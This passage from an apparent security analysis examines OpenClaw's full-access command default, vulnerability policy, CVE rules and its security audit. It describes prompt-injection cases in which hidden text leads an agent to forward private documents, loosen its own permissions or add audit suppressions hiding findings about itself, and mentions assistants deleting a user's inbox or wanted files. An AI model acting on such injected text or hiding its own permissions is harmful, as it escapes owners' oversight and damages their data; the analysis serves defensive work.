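The developers also assume that nobody hostile shares the gateway. This assumption needs no defence for a person living alone, but it is less certain for a family or a company, and the product has moved towards shared use. Rudolph says that shared cloud sessions, in which a colleague can join or take over a task with its context intact, have turned OpenClaw into "a multiplayer experience". The trust model permits this among people who trust one another. But each additional person adds another account that someone could steal and more documents that the model may read, and full mode gives an attacker the same access through any of these routes.

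Some gateways are also open to people their owners never considered, either because an operator changed the local-only default or because OpenClaw runs from a container image, which accepts outside connections from the start. The short explainer *what is open claw?* reports that publicly exposed deployments grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 within weeks. The figure is second-hand and useful only as an order of magnitude. It seems to date from the first surge of interest after the November 2025 release, probably before full mode became the default, so it can't measure the effect of that change.

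Counts of exposed gateways, such as the figure of 21,000, can easily be misread as counts of computers on which any stranger could run commands. An internet scan can find computers that respond in a way typical of OpenClaw, but it usually doesn't establish whether a visitor could log in or which permission mode the owner had chosen. OpenClaw's setup guide from March 2026 had the program generate a login token automatically, even for gateways that accepted only local connections.

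Approval prompts would do little against an intruder who logged in with full operator rights, because an operator can change the approvals policy remotely. Exposure is therefore mainly a reason for strict network and login defaults. It also counts against full mode in the narrower case where a flaw or careless setting lets a stranger send the assistant messages but not change its configuration. In full mode, the stranger would only have to persuade the model to run a command, whereas with prompts on, the owner would also have to approve it.

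### Work that nobody is there to approve

An always-on assistant does much of its work while its owner is asleep or busy. The nightly photo backup in the previous section failed under the cautious policy because nobody could answer the prompt. *Safer Than YOLO*, by OpenClaw's developers, defends full mode as useful for "trusted local automation" and for runs that another system already isolates.

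Failed jobs are a real problem, and an owner who wakes up to three of them will probably loosen the policy. But this is only a reason to give unattended work a rule that doesn't depend on a person answering at that moment. An allowlist or a scheduled job with a fixed command would do, and `auto` lets a reviewing model decide many of the remaining cases. All of these take more effort than full mode. Someone has to write the list and fix it when a job changes, and a reviewing model adds delay and perhaps expense.

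Mistakes also do more damage when no one is there to stop them. Summer Yue, the Meta director whose assistant began deleting her inbox, stopped it by running to her computer. If she had been asleep, it would have continued until it finished. Anthropic's defaults reflect this difference, since Claude Code refuses unapproved actions in scripted runs but lets a model review them when a user is present.

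Owners can also often be reached when they are away from the computer. OpenClaw can send approval prompts from ordinary conversations to Slack, Telegram and iMessage. Release 2026.4.2, which turned prompts off by default, also turned on chat approvals automatically for operators whose channels supported them. Someone who gives the assistant a job by phone can usually answer a prompt by phone too. Unattended work is therefore a weak reason to remove prompts from conversations, though it does justify a separate policy for scheduled jobs.

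### The cost of asking

Prompts also take time, and people who see many of them stop reading them. *Safer Than YOLO* calls the mode that asks a human first "noisy for busy agents". If an owner presses "allow" every time, the prompts delay the work without protecting anything.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made the general version of this argument in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), arguing that people who ignore security advice are often being rational. The advice requires some effort from everyone every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims, and banks often refund their losses. Herley estimated that an hour spent by all adult internet users in the United States is worth about $2.6 billion in total. Advice that takes even a few minutes of everyone's time therefore has to prevent very large losses to be worthwhile.

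The same calculation applies to approval prompts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, each prompt takes ten seconds, and prompts would prevent a 1% yearly chance of losing $10,000. The prompts are then worth 1% of $10,000, or $100 a year. One prompt a day takes about an hour a year and costs $20, so prompts are worth their cost up to about five a day. Fifty a day would take 51 hours a year and cost about $1,000. They would probably also prevent less harm, because the owner would read each one less carefully.

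On these figures, a good default for a busy agent is to ask about a few unusual commands rather than every command. An allowlist and a reviewing model both reduce the number of prompts. The calculation supports full mode only if the expected loss is very small or nothing can reduce that number.

Herley's reasoning also applies only partly to these assistants. A bank can refund stolen money, but it can't restore a deleted photo archive or recall a leaked email. The calculation also counts only the owner's losses, and leaves out harm to others, such as the person who lost their place at the gym because of someone else's settings. An owner can therefore rationally accept a risk that does more harm than good once everyone affected is counted.

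Herley's argument against constant prompts is also an argument against relying on a hardening guide. OpenClaw's developers publish hardened configurations and leave it to operators to apply them. If people reasonably skip security advice that takes time, many operators will never open the guide and will keep the default permanently.

The developers seem to expect most people to keep the default. At the end of *Safer Than YOLO*, they say they are "not forcing" a switch to `auto` yet, although any operator who disliked `auto` could return to full mode with a short command. The word "forcing" makes sense only if they think few people would switch back. The complaints of March 2026 also suggest that people tend to keep defaults, since some users who could have restored their tools with one setting reported a fault instead.

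### Fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case for strict defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a program has no access until somebody grants it. They argued that users notice and complain when a strict system wrongly refuses something, but when a permissive system wrongly allows something, the mistake can remain hidden for a long time because everything appears to work.

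Developers will hear far more from users about defaults that are too strict than about defaults that are too loose. Users filed bug reports about OpenClaw's `messaging` profile within days, because they asked for something and didn't get it. An owner whose inbox watcher has a shell tool it never needs sees nothing wrong and has nothing to report. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to which kind of default does more harm.

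In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder asked for "psychological acceptability" as well as strictness, meaning that protection should be easy enough for people to routinely apply it correctly. A mode that prompts users fifty times a day does badly by this standard. The `messaging` profile did too, because the tool seemed broken to some users and they had no obvious way to grant it more access.

In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies abroad similarly ask software makers to ship products in a secure configuration. They also propose replacing hardening guides, which give customers instructions for securing a product, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing its secure defaults. The guidance is voluntary and aimed more at commercial manufacturers than at free open-source projects.

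In March 2026, OpenClaw's documentation advised starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening it as confidence grows. OpenClaw's defaults follow this advice for access to the assistant but not for the assistant's own commands. *Security* describes the defaults as conservative and gives local-only connections, pairing codes and allowlisted groups as examples, but not command execution. For commands, full mode starts with nearly the largest access and leaves the operator to narrow it.

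### When the default holds

Full mode is reasonable on a computer where a mistake or a successful attack would do little damage, such as the old desktop that sorts scanned receipts. Only the owner can give the assistant orders there, and it reads nothing written by strangers. The account holds copies of files that also exist elsewhere, and it has no logins that would let the assistant spend money or interfere with other people's bookings. The interruption from prompts would outweigh the little harm they might prevent.

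Not every computer has to meet all of these conditions. A disposable virtual machine with no personal data and no useful logins can read hostile web pages in full mode, because a manipulated model would find little to steal or destroy. It would still need limits on its network access, since a hijacked machine can attack others. An everyday laptop holds much more to steal or destroy. It has a single trusted operator, as OpenClaw requires, but it also has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and the operator's identity doesn't reduce the damage. Full mode is acceptable on a team's gateway only while its members trust one another and the machine holds nothing too sensitive to risk exposing through one carelessly handled document.

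The owner also has to know that full mode is on. *Safer Than YOLO* reserves it for environments that are already isolated or "deliberately trusted". A person who installed OpenClaw and never saw the setting has not deliberately trusted the environment it runs in.

The main weakness of full mode as a default, rather than as a setting that an informed operator selects, is that the installer applies it without knowing whether it is running on a spare desktop or on a laptop with ten years of correspondence. Unnecessary access is also a worse error than unnecessary prompts, because the owner may permanently lose files, whereas prompts take up some time and can be turned off with a short command. For a computer with personal data on it, the arguments favour `auto` with a person as the fallback, provided that the reviewing model is good enough. They also favour asking plainly during setup what the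 computer holds and what the assistant will read, which would avoid repeating the confusion of March 2026.

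## When a permissive setting counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers do not class full mode as a vulnerability, although it may be a poor default for a laptop full of personal mail. When developers accept a report as a vulnerability, they normally fix the code, publish an advisory and name the version that users should install. If they close the report as intended behaviour, they issue no fix, and a scanner that compares version numbers with a list of known flaws will not flag the setting. An operator who wants protection then has to change the settings.

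### Vulnerabilities, insecure defaults, misconfigurations and accepted risks

The international CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program authorises organisations, many of them software makers, to assign standard identifiers to publicly known flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". A gateway that accepts a wrong password has a vulnerability under either part of the definition.

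An insecure default is a starting value that leaves a product exposed until someone changes it. The research organisation MITRE lists this weakness as entry 1188, *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The entry covers defaults that are insecure as shipped but that developers intend an installer or administrator to change. Developers often choose open defaults to make a product easy to use, and assume that the administrator can or should tighten them later. By early December 2026, a public database had linked 567 recorded vulnerabilities to this entry, so an insecure default can be a vulnerability.

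Full mode only partly fits MITRE's entry, which describes defaults that somebody is supposed to replace. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* calls full mode "the chosen default for trusted-operator setups" and advises operators to tighten it only when their threat model requires that, so the developers do not expect every operator to change it.

In ordinary usage, a misconfiguration is a setting that is wrong for where it is used, even though the program behaves as documented. For example, an owner who wants to reach the gateway from a phone might accidentally open it to the whole internet. An accepted risk is a danger that the responsible person knows about and has decided to live with. The same setting can be either, and full mode is an accepted risk only if the owner knows it is on.

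### Defaults under the CVE rules

The CVE Program recommends treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but warns that these decisions are complicated and more open to dispute than most. Its rules then separate several situations:

| Setting | Is it a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| A default with poorly documented, surprising or unexpected security behaviour | It should count as one |
| A default that enables direct exploitation | It should count as one |
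| A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | The organisation may decide that it is not one |
| A well-documented or commonly understood change from the default, made by an authorised user | It should not count as one |

An earlier CVE rule recommended counting insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. In a discussion of that rule, members of the CVE Program objected that "insecure" is subjective and changes meaning over time. Some also worried that vendors would make worse design choices to avoid receiving an identifier. They repeatedly returned to the "element of surprise", which is prominent in the current rules.

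By late 2026, full mode was arguably well documented, since OpenClaw's developers publish the exact values and their reasons for them. The case for calling the documentation consistent is weaker, because in May the project's own trust page still described the old default. It is also unclear how many people who install OpenClaw on a laptop know about the setting. Even if they all did, the rules permit an organisation to exempt such a default but do not require it.

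It is harder to say whether full mode can be exploited directly. It does not let a stranger connect to the gateway. The stranger would have to get instructions to the model, and the model would have to follow them. A useful comparison is an October 2026 case involving Unreal Engine, Epic Games' software for building video games. The engine shipped with an empty filter on the kinds of link that game content could open, so on Windows, a game that loaded certain player-made content could run a malicious file. An outside group, AHA!, recorded this as an insecure default and scored its severity at 7.7 out of 10.

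In both products, the default settings permit execution, and a stranger's content can trigger it. The game engine follows the content's instruction automatically, whereas OpenClaw's model may refuse. This is a fair reason not to call full mode directly exploitable, but refusal depends on the model, and operators can connect weak ones.

### OpenClaw's test for reports

OpenClaw's developers apply a narrower test. They look for evidence that an attacker crossed a documented boundary by getting past authentication, tool policy, an approval or allowlist, or a sandbox. Under an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, reporters who want the fastest handling should identify the vulnerable code, reproduce the problem on a current version, show an effect on a documented boundary, and confirm that the attack does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway.

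The developers attribute these demands to the volume of findings from AI-powered scanners. A scanner can easily detect that a program runs shell commands and report this as remote code execution, even though the owner installed the program to run them.

OpenClaw's *Incident response*, from July 2026, applies the same test in two steps. The developers first decide whether a report describes a security issue or only possible hardening, meaning an optional extra protection. They then rate its severity, based largely on the boundary. A verified bypass with limited preconditions rates high, while a gap in a secondary protection with no demonstrated bypass rates low.

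The test includes approvals, even though the developers class them as guardrails. The two positions are compatible because the developers promise only that OpenClaw will hold a command until someone approves it when the policy requires approval, not that an approved command is harmless. A way around the approval prompt is therefore a vulnerability.

The same reasoning covers permissions within a gateway. The GitLab Advisory Database's *Mutating internal /allowlist chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026) describes a flaw that let a connection with limited permissions change the list of approved senders, a power reserved for administrators. Similar commands already required administrator permission, so the reporter argued that this was "a missing check" on an existing boundary, not a request for a new one. The advisory rated the flaw medium severity, and OpenClaw fixed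 it. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-28473* records a related flaw that let a connection answer approval prompts without permission.

### Findings closed as "not vulnerabilities by design"

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's trust-model page has a section called "Not vulnerabilities by design", which lists common reports that the developers close without action. Some of these reports are mistaken. For example, one is about missing signature checks on a route for incoming Discord messages, but the code has no such route.

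Other reports concern a default that looks more permissive than it is if the reporter overlooks a security check. By default, OpenClaw can approve a new paired device automatically, but the gateway first logs in to the device over SSH, a secure remote-login protocol, and confirms that the device's cryptographic key exactly matches the one in the request. The key must belong to an account that the operator controls.

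The list also covers powers that the developers grant on purpose, such as an agent's ability to read every session on its gateway, and attacks that consist only of prompt injection. The Discord report describes no risk, but prompt injection can do serious harm, such as making an assistant send the owner's tax return to a stranger. An operator can therefore infer very little about how dangerous an issue is from the label "closed as no-action".

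### Four cases

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to free up disk space, and in full mode it deletes a folder of old project files that the owner wanted to keep. By OpenClaw's test, this is not a vulnerability, because the configuration allowed the command and nothing bypassed a check. If the owner had required approval for every command and the assistant had deleted the same files with the same command without a prompt, that would be a vulnerability.

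Suppose text in an email gets the assistant to forward a private document. The developers would close a report of this because the assistant already had permission to read documents and send mail. The CVE rules offer some support for this, since they recommend against counting the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. OpenClaw's labels around outside text are arguably this kind of detection. If the email had instead led a sandboxed assistant to read a file outside its sandbox, the developers would have a sandbox flaw to fix, and the injection would only be the means of exploiting it.

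The clearest case of a vulnerability is a stranger gaining operator access. The GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) describes a flaw that could give an attacker control of a gateway after its owner clicked a malicious link. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer.) Even gateways that accepted only local connections were at risk. Because the attacker got past authentication, this was a vulnerability whatever command policy the owner had chosen. A strict policy would have helped little, because the attacker could then have changed the sandbox and tool settings.

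The fourth case is an agent that loosens its own permissions. Suppose the gateway's configuration restricts an agent to an allowlist. If the owner finds this tedious and switches to full mode, that is policy, because the owner is entitled to make that decision. But suppose the owner asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page leads the model to make the same change. The configuration file ends up identical, but nobody with authority over it chose the new setting.

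In general terms, OpenClaw's advisories count it as a vulnerability when a manipulated model can make lasting changes to settings reserved for the operator, and OSV lists one such flaw as high severity. OpenClaw's developers treat these changes as a flaw because the model is, in the words of their Security Policy, "not a trusted principal", meaning that its decisions carry no authority of their own. Much of the concern is that a loosened setting survives a restart and applies to every later task, whereas a single injected command does its damage once.

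The owner might also ask the assistant to turn the prompts off. That is a legitimate decision, but the gateway can't reliably distinguish the model's resulting request from one inspired by a web page. A guard on the setting therefore has to refuse both requests or get confirmation from a person through a route the model doesn't control, which is slightly less convenient for the owner.

The distinction is less clear when the agent also has an unrestricted shell, which can change the same file without the guarded settings tool. The Security Policy excludes reports that claim only that commands run on the host when no sandbox is active, so a report about changing the file through the shell would probably be rejected, even though the resulting change is the same. This is consistent with what the developers promised, since they guarded the settings tool but not the shell.

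### How Microsoft draws the line for Windows

Microsoft sorted reports this way before OpenClaw's developers did. It has published its criteria for Windows since 2018 and last revised them in May 2026. If a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for a future version.

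Microsoft names the boundaries it defends, such as the separation between two users' accounts and between a website and the rest of the computer. Components do not count as boundaries unless Microsoft names them. It also lists things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. For example, Microsoft does not promise to keep administrators out of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, because they can already switch off security features and remove updates. OpenClaw applies the same reasoning when it treats anyone who can edit the configuration as a trusted operator.

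Microsoft and OpenClaw also agree about allowlists. Windows can restrict which programs may run, and Microsoft defends this as a security feature, but it does not count bypasses that misuse an already permitted program as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw similarly excludes reports that claim only that its approvals do not account for everything an interpreter can load.

User Account Control, the Windows dialogue that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, is the closest counterpart to an OpenClaw approval prompt. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, an additional layer with known limits. Microsoft pays no bounties for bypasses and, by default, does not issue security updates to fix them. OpenClaw's developers promise more by accepting a bypass of an approval prompt as a vulnerability.

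Microsoft has since designed a stronger replacement for User Account Control. *Administrator protection* describes this Windows 11 feature as a new security boundary and includes a commitment to fix reported security bugs. In announcing the feature, Microsoft warned readers not to confuse it with User Account Control. The user still approves each administrative action, but Windows then carries it out through a separate hidden account and discards the administrator rights when the program ends. Microsoft withdrew the feature after an October 2025 update and, in April 2026, still planned to release it later.

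Turning the consent prompt into a security boundary required a different design, because a prompt offers limited protection when the program requesting consent shares an account with everything it might tamper with. An OpenClaw agent that runs commands under its owner's account has much the same problem, so OpenClaw's developers could not make approvals a strong boundary just by promising to fix more bugs.

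### Whether a vendor can define harm out of scope

A vendor that writes its own list of security boundaries can leave out the dangers it finds hardest to fix, and could in principle reduce its count of vulnerabilities by shortening that list. OpenClaw's Security Policy excludes attacks that rely only on prompt injection, which may be the most likely way for an outsider to harm an owner. It also excludes "using OpenClaw in ways that the docs recommend not to", a category the developers can enlarge by adding warnings to the documentation.

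The usual argument against calling a permissive setting a vulnerability is that nobody can break a boundary the developers never promised. If every successful manipulation of a model counted as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, the project would always have one, because no known method makes models fully resistant. An advisory would have no patch for users to install. It is more useful to state plainly that approvals do not isolate hostile users, because operators then know to set up a separate machine.

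The reply is strongest for people who read the documentation. Someone who installs an assistant and asks it to summarise their mail may reasonably assume that an incoming email can't run commands on the computer, whatever the developers have written elsewhere. The CVE definition allows for this view because it includes implicit security policies. It does not specify whose expectations count, but a vendor's list of exclusions cannot by itself settle whether a setting is a vulnerability.

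The CVE Program also limits the vendor's control over the outcome. The vendor normally gets the first chance to assign an identifier, but if the issue is already public and the vendor declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. Anyone who disagrees can open a dispute, and an organisation that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier. The rules also allow for changing attitudes, citing unencrypted protocols, which people once accepted and later came to regard as vulnerable. People could come to see full access without prompts the same way.

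OpenClaw's test is a sensible way to decide which reports need a code fix, but a poor measure of how safe an installation is. An operator can run a version with no known vulnerabilities and still lose a photo archive to a permitted command.

### The trust page and the security policy

Contradictions in the documentation are more serious because the developers rely on documented boundaries. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's trust page included the statement "nothing is out of scope", while the Security Policy had a long section headed "Out of Scope". The two can be reconciled because the trust page lists the components that the security programme covers, including the mobile apps, plugins and ClawHub, the project's marketplace for skills, while the policy lists types of report. A malicious skill on ClawHub can therefore fall within the programme, even though the policy excludes a report that only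 shows a malicious plugin misusing the rights its owner gave it.

The two pages conflict on the command policy. The trust page listed the default as `deny`, with prompts for unlisted commands, and recommended checking that the setting was not `full` "unless intended". OpenClaw had already made `full` the default in early April. The trust page's description probably predated that change, but a reader in May could not have known which page was correct.

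The trust page also stated that OpenClaw isolates conversations by session key, but the trust-model page describes the key only as a way to route messages. A researcher who relied on the trust page could have reported a broken boundary in good faith, and the developers could have closed the report by citing the trust-model page. If what counts as a vulnerability depends on documented promises, the developers need to keep those promises in one place or update every copy together.

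### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold on the EU market. Manufacturers must supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and a way to return them to their original state, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a product made to that customer's order. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main requirements, including the one on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027.

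The Act ties the requirement to a risk assessment rather than banning particular settings such as full mode. In that assessment, the manufacturer must consider the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the environment and assets involved. This gives manufacturers less room to define harm as out of scope than OpenClaw's test does. Even if a manufacturer wrote that its assistant was meant for isolated machines, the assessment would have to account for the foreseeable fact that people install personal assistants on personal laptops. Fines for breaching the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

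The Act does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. Publishing code or accepting donations without seeking a profit does not by itself make a project commercial. Lighter duties apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, depending on their involvement, report certain vulnerabilities and incidents. They do not have to meet the manufacturers' requirement for secure defaults, and they are exempt from the Act's fines.

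The OpenClaw Foundation's position would depend on how it supports the software and whether it earns money from supplying it. A company that sold small computers in the EU with OpenClaw preinstalled would be in a clearer position. As the product's manufacturer, it would have to assess the risks and supply a secure default configuration, even though the open-source project ships full mode.

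## How a security audit grades a permissive setting

OpenClaw's developers issue no fix for full mode, so an operator has to check the settings to know whether it is on. The command `openclaw security audit` does this, and is designed to grade full mode as a warning when only approved people can message the assistant and as critical when anyone can.

### What the audit reads

The audit reads the gateway's configuration, the approvals data and the permissions on OpenClaw's files. It uses these to determine who can message the assistant, which tools an injected instruction could reach, whether other machines can connect to the gateway, and whether other accounts on the computer can read OpenClaw's stored passwords. OpenClaw recommends running the audit after any configuration change and before opening the gateway to a network.

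An ordinary audit is quick because it does not load plugin code. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, as of 23 November 2026, the `--deep` option also contacts the running gateway and runs any security checks that plugins supply. It then scans plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns.

According to OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, as of 5 December 2026, that scan covers at most 500 source files per plugin or skill, starting with the files that a plugin declares as its entry points. It skips files larger than 1 MiB and stops after 100,000 directory entries. When the scan stops at a limit, the audit warns that some files went unchecked, which doesn't mean it found them dangerous.

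The scanner checks code line by line for patterns such as functions that start other programs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *openclaw threat model maestro framework analysis*. A legitimate backup plugin may need to start other programs, so a match only identifies code for the operator to review. A skill can also do harm without any suspicious code, because its instructions to the model are ordinary English.

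### Findings and severities

Each finding has an identifier, a severity, a title and an explanation, and most also include a suggested remedy. The identifier `fs.config.perms_writable`, for example, means other accounts on the computer can change the configuration file. The prefix `fs` stands for file system, `gateway` covers network access and logins, and `tools.exec` covers commands. The December catalogue lists more than 120 identifiers and is marked as incomplete.

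A script can use identifiers to track a finding from week to week, but some identifiers don't last. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* listed a separate critical finding for turning off device checks for the web interface, but the December catalogue no longer includes it. If a finding disappears from the report after an update, the operator should check whether the problem was actually fixed.

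The developers assign severities check by check, without a scoring formula. The catalogue's examples suggest how they use the three levels:

| Severity | Typical use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `info` | Something the operator should know | The owner's private Tailscale network can reach the gateway |
| `warn` | A weakened protection, or settings that conflict | Other accounts can read the conversation files |
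| `critical` | Someone else could take control or read secrets | Other accounts can change the configuration file |

The audit can report a critical finding when nothing is broken. For example, if the operator lets a separate proxy server handle logins, the audit marks this as critical even when the proxy is set up correctly, because the gateway now depends on it. The finding is meant to prompt the operator to check the proxy.

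Many checks can produce more than one severity. For example, allowing web pages from any site to connect to the gateway's web interface is a warning if the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, and critical if it accepts them from elsewhere. Severity can also depend on the model. The audit flags models of up to 300 billion parameters that have web tools and no sandbox, on the assumption that smaller models are easier to manipulate.

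### Full mode alone and with open channels

On its own, full mode only triggers a warning, which OpenClaw calls "a broad posture warning, not proof of a bug". Full mode isn't on the developers' priority list for dealing with findings, which starts with assistants that have tools and accept messages from anyone.

The grade rises when full mode coincides with an open channel, meaning a chat service whose settings accept direct messages or group messages from anyone. OpenClaw (2026) published the code for this check, and a copy dated 18 April shows the following logic, rewritten here as pseudocode:

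```
agents = the default agent and every other configured agent

for each agent:
    level = the agent's own security value,
            or else the gateway-wide value,
            or else "deny"

full    = agents whose level is "full"
enabled = agents whose level is not "deny"
open    = chat settings that accept messages from anyone

if there is any agent in full:
    report "security_full_configured"
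    severity: critical if anything is open, otherwise warn

if anything is open and there is any agent in enabled:
    report "open_channels_with_exec"
    severity: critical if any agent is in full, otherwise warn
```

The full identifiers of the two findings are `tools.exec.security_full_configured` and `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec`. OpenClaw's (2026) tests for the same code confirm the intended grades. The second finding should be a warning when a Discord group is open and an allowlist is in use. Both findings should be critical when Slack direct messages are open and full mode is on.

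The code never checks which agent an open channel leads to. Suppose a gateway has a public agent that cannot run commands and a private agent in full mode, and only the public agent answers in an open Discord channel. The audit would still grade both findings critical. The stricter grade is defensible because, under OpenClaw's current defaults, an unsandboxed agent with session tools can send messages to other agents, so hostile text in the Discord channel might reach the private agent through the public one.

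Other false alarms are harder to justify. The April code checks only the gateway's configuration for the full-mode finding. It ignores the host policy, the `ask` value, the sandbox and the list of denied tools. In the earlier `rsync` example, the owner left the configuration at `full` without setting it explicitly, and set the host to an allowlist with prompts. If the owner had written `full` into the configuration, this code would warn about it, even though OpenClaw would hold every unlisted command for approval. `openclaw approvals get` is a better guide to what will happen to a command.

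### An untouched default and an explicit choice

In April, an operator who had never set a command policy and one who had deliberately chosen full mode could get different audit reports. The audit code treats a missing `security` value as `deny`, but OpenClaw had made full mode the default earlier that month, so a new installation with no value set ran commands without asking. If nothing filled in the value before the audit ran, the audit would have reported neither finding.

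The audit warned users who typed `full` into the configuration but not those who had the same setting by default. This is backwards, because the users who typed it already knew about the setting. The same code also warned about every ordinary local gateway that had the web interface turned on and no trusted proxy configured, so a new user would have seen a warning about a missing proxy but none about an assistant that could run any command.

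The advice attached to the finding also conflicted with the installer, which was giving full mode to everyone. The advice was to reserve that mode for "tightly scoped break-glass agents only", meaning agents for emergencies. The developers most likely changed the default without updating the audit at the same time.

It is unclear whether they have since closed the gap. In June, the catalogue described the finding simply as host commands running with `security="full"`. The December version covers full mode that is set explicitly or that runs with `ask: "off"`. An untouched installation has prompts off, so it would produce the finding if the audit checks the effective value of `ask`, but not if it checks only for an explicitly configured value. The catalogue's short descriptions don't specify which. An operator can find out by running the audit on a new installation before and after setting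 `tools.exec.mode: full` in the configuration.

### The three deployments

The table below applies the April code to the dedicated machine, the everyday laptop and the team channel. Every result is an inference from the code, not recorded output. The results in the middle column assume that the missing value is still missing when the audit runs.

| Deployment | Full mode by default | Full mode written into the configuration |
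|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine, messages from the owner only | Neither finding | One warning |
| Everyday laptop, messages from the owner only | Neither finding | One warning |
| Team channel, messages from listed members | Neither finding | One warning |
| Team channel, messages from anyone in it | Neither finding | Two critical findings |

The audit would probably have flagged the open team channel even with the default unchanged. A separate check, which OpenClaw already documented in February, looks for open groups that can reach command or file tools without a sandbox. Another check, for gateways that seem to have several users, would probably produce a warning for both versions of the team channel.

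The dedicated machine and the laptop get the same grade, although a successful attack would lose the owner some scanned receipts on the dedicated machine and years of correspondence on the laptop. The audit doesn't assess what files the computer holds or how much their loss would matter. It also counts only chat channels as open, so these two checks don't cover the mail that the laptop's assistant reads. For a single owner, then, the checks follow OpenClaw's own trust model by measuring who can give the assistant orders, but they miss the main danger to the laptop.

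The audit's list of dangerous settings has a similar gap. In May 2026, OpenClaw's list included a setting that lets the file-patching tool change files outside the workspace. It didn't include full mode, which lets an assistant change the same files with a shell command. The audit rates both as warnings, but someone who looked only for settings labelled dangerous would miss full mode, the broader permission.

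### Access between agents

The audit interprets the default access between agents in light of another setting. If an owner has a household agent and a work agent on one gateway, each can read the other's conversations by default. OpenClaw accepts this within one trust boundary.

If neither agent has a sandbox or special restrictions, the audit reports the access as `info`. If the owner then sandboxes only the household agent, the finding becomes a warning. If the owner sandboxes both, the audit no longer reports the finding, as long as the sandbox keeps its usual limits on session tools.

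Sandboxing the household agent makes the audit report worse because the audit treats the sandbox as a sign that the owner trusts the two agents differently. The sandbox restricts what the household agent can read, but it doesn't hide that agent's conversations from the work agent. The warning is meant for owners who think the sandbox separates the two agents completely. Restricting one agent's tools also worsens the grade, as do signs that several people use the gateway.

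The evidence is indirect, though. The owner may have sandboxed the household agent only because it tries out new skills, not to keep its conversations private. In that case the warning is a nuisance, and the developers' suggested fix, restricting which agents may read or message each other, might hinder work the owner wants them to share.

### What automatic repair changes

The `--fix` option makes a few repairs that are unlikely to break anything. It restricts OpenClaw's files and folders so that only the owner's account can open them. It also changes common group settings from accepting anyone to accepting only listed senders. The catalogue marks 15 of its more than 120 entries as automatically fixable, and all 15 concern file permissions.

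The command doesn't change full mode. According to OpenClaw, it won't disable tools, replace passwords, change the gateway's network exposure or remove plugins. The documented repairs also don't include restricting who can send direct messages. A gateway that accepts direct messages from anyone and uses full mode would therefore probably still have two critical findings after a successful repair.

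This caution is sensible because a program can safely stop strangers from reading a password file, but it cannot determine whether an assistant needs the shell. An update that removed the command and file tools in March 2026 drew complaints, and a mistaken repair would cause the same problem. The operator has to read the second report, because a completed repair may have fixed only the smaller problems.

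From February until at least June, `--fix` also restored a setting that removes secrets from logs. By late November the developers had dropped this repair, and the December catalogue no longer has a finding for the setting. The catalogue now describes the log file as raw and possibly containing login details.

### Suppressions

An operator who has deliberately accepted full mode doesn't need the same warning every week. A suppression removes a known finding from the list and the totals. Each suppression applies to one exact identifier. It can also require certain words in the finding's title or explanation, and can include a reason, such as "dedicated machine, no personal data".

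Suppressed findings stay in a separate part of the machine-readable report, and the ordinary report includes an `info` finding, which can't be suppressed, to show that suppressions exist. The audit reports each dangerous setting separately, so accepting one does not hide the others. In April it put them all into a single finding.

Suppressions don't take severity into account. Suppose the owner of a private gateway suppresses the full-mode warning and later opens a Slack channel to everyone. The finding rises to critical but keeps its identifier, so the old suppression still hides it. Making the suppression also match particular words in the warning doesn't help, at least with the April code, because the critical version repeats the warning's text and adds to it. The owner would still see the second finding, about open channels that can reach commands, which has its own identifier, unless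 they had suppressed it too.

The assistant may also be able to add a suppression. In August 2026, OpenClaw required approval before an agent's shell command could add or remove one, unless commands already ran in full mode with prompts off. The current documentation replaces this rule with the ordinary command policy, on the grounds that inspecting a command's text can't reliably protect the configuration. Under either rule, the default settings let a manipulated assistant hide a finding about its own permissions without asking anyone. The notice would still appear, but an owner who had already added suppressions would have no reason to find it suspicious. Comparing the current list with an approved copy, stored where the assistant can't write, would reveal the addition.

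### How other audits record exceptions

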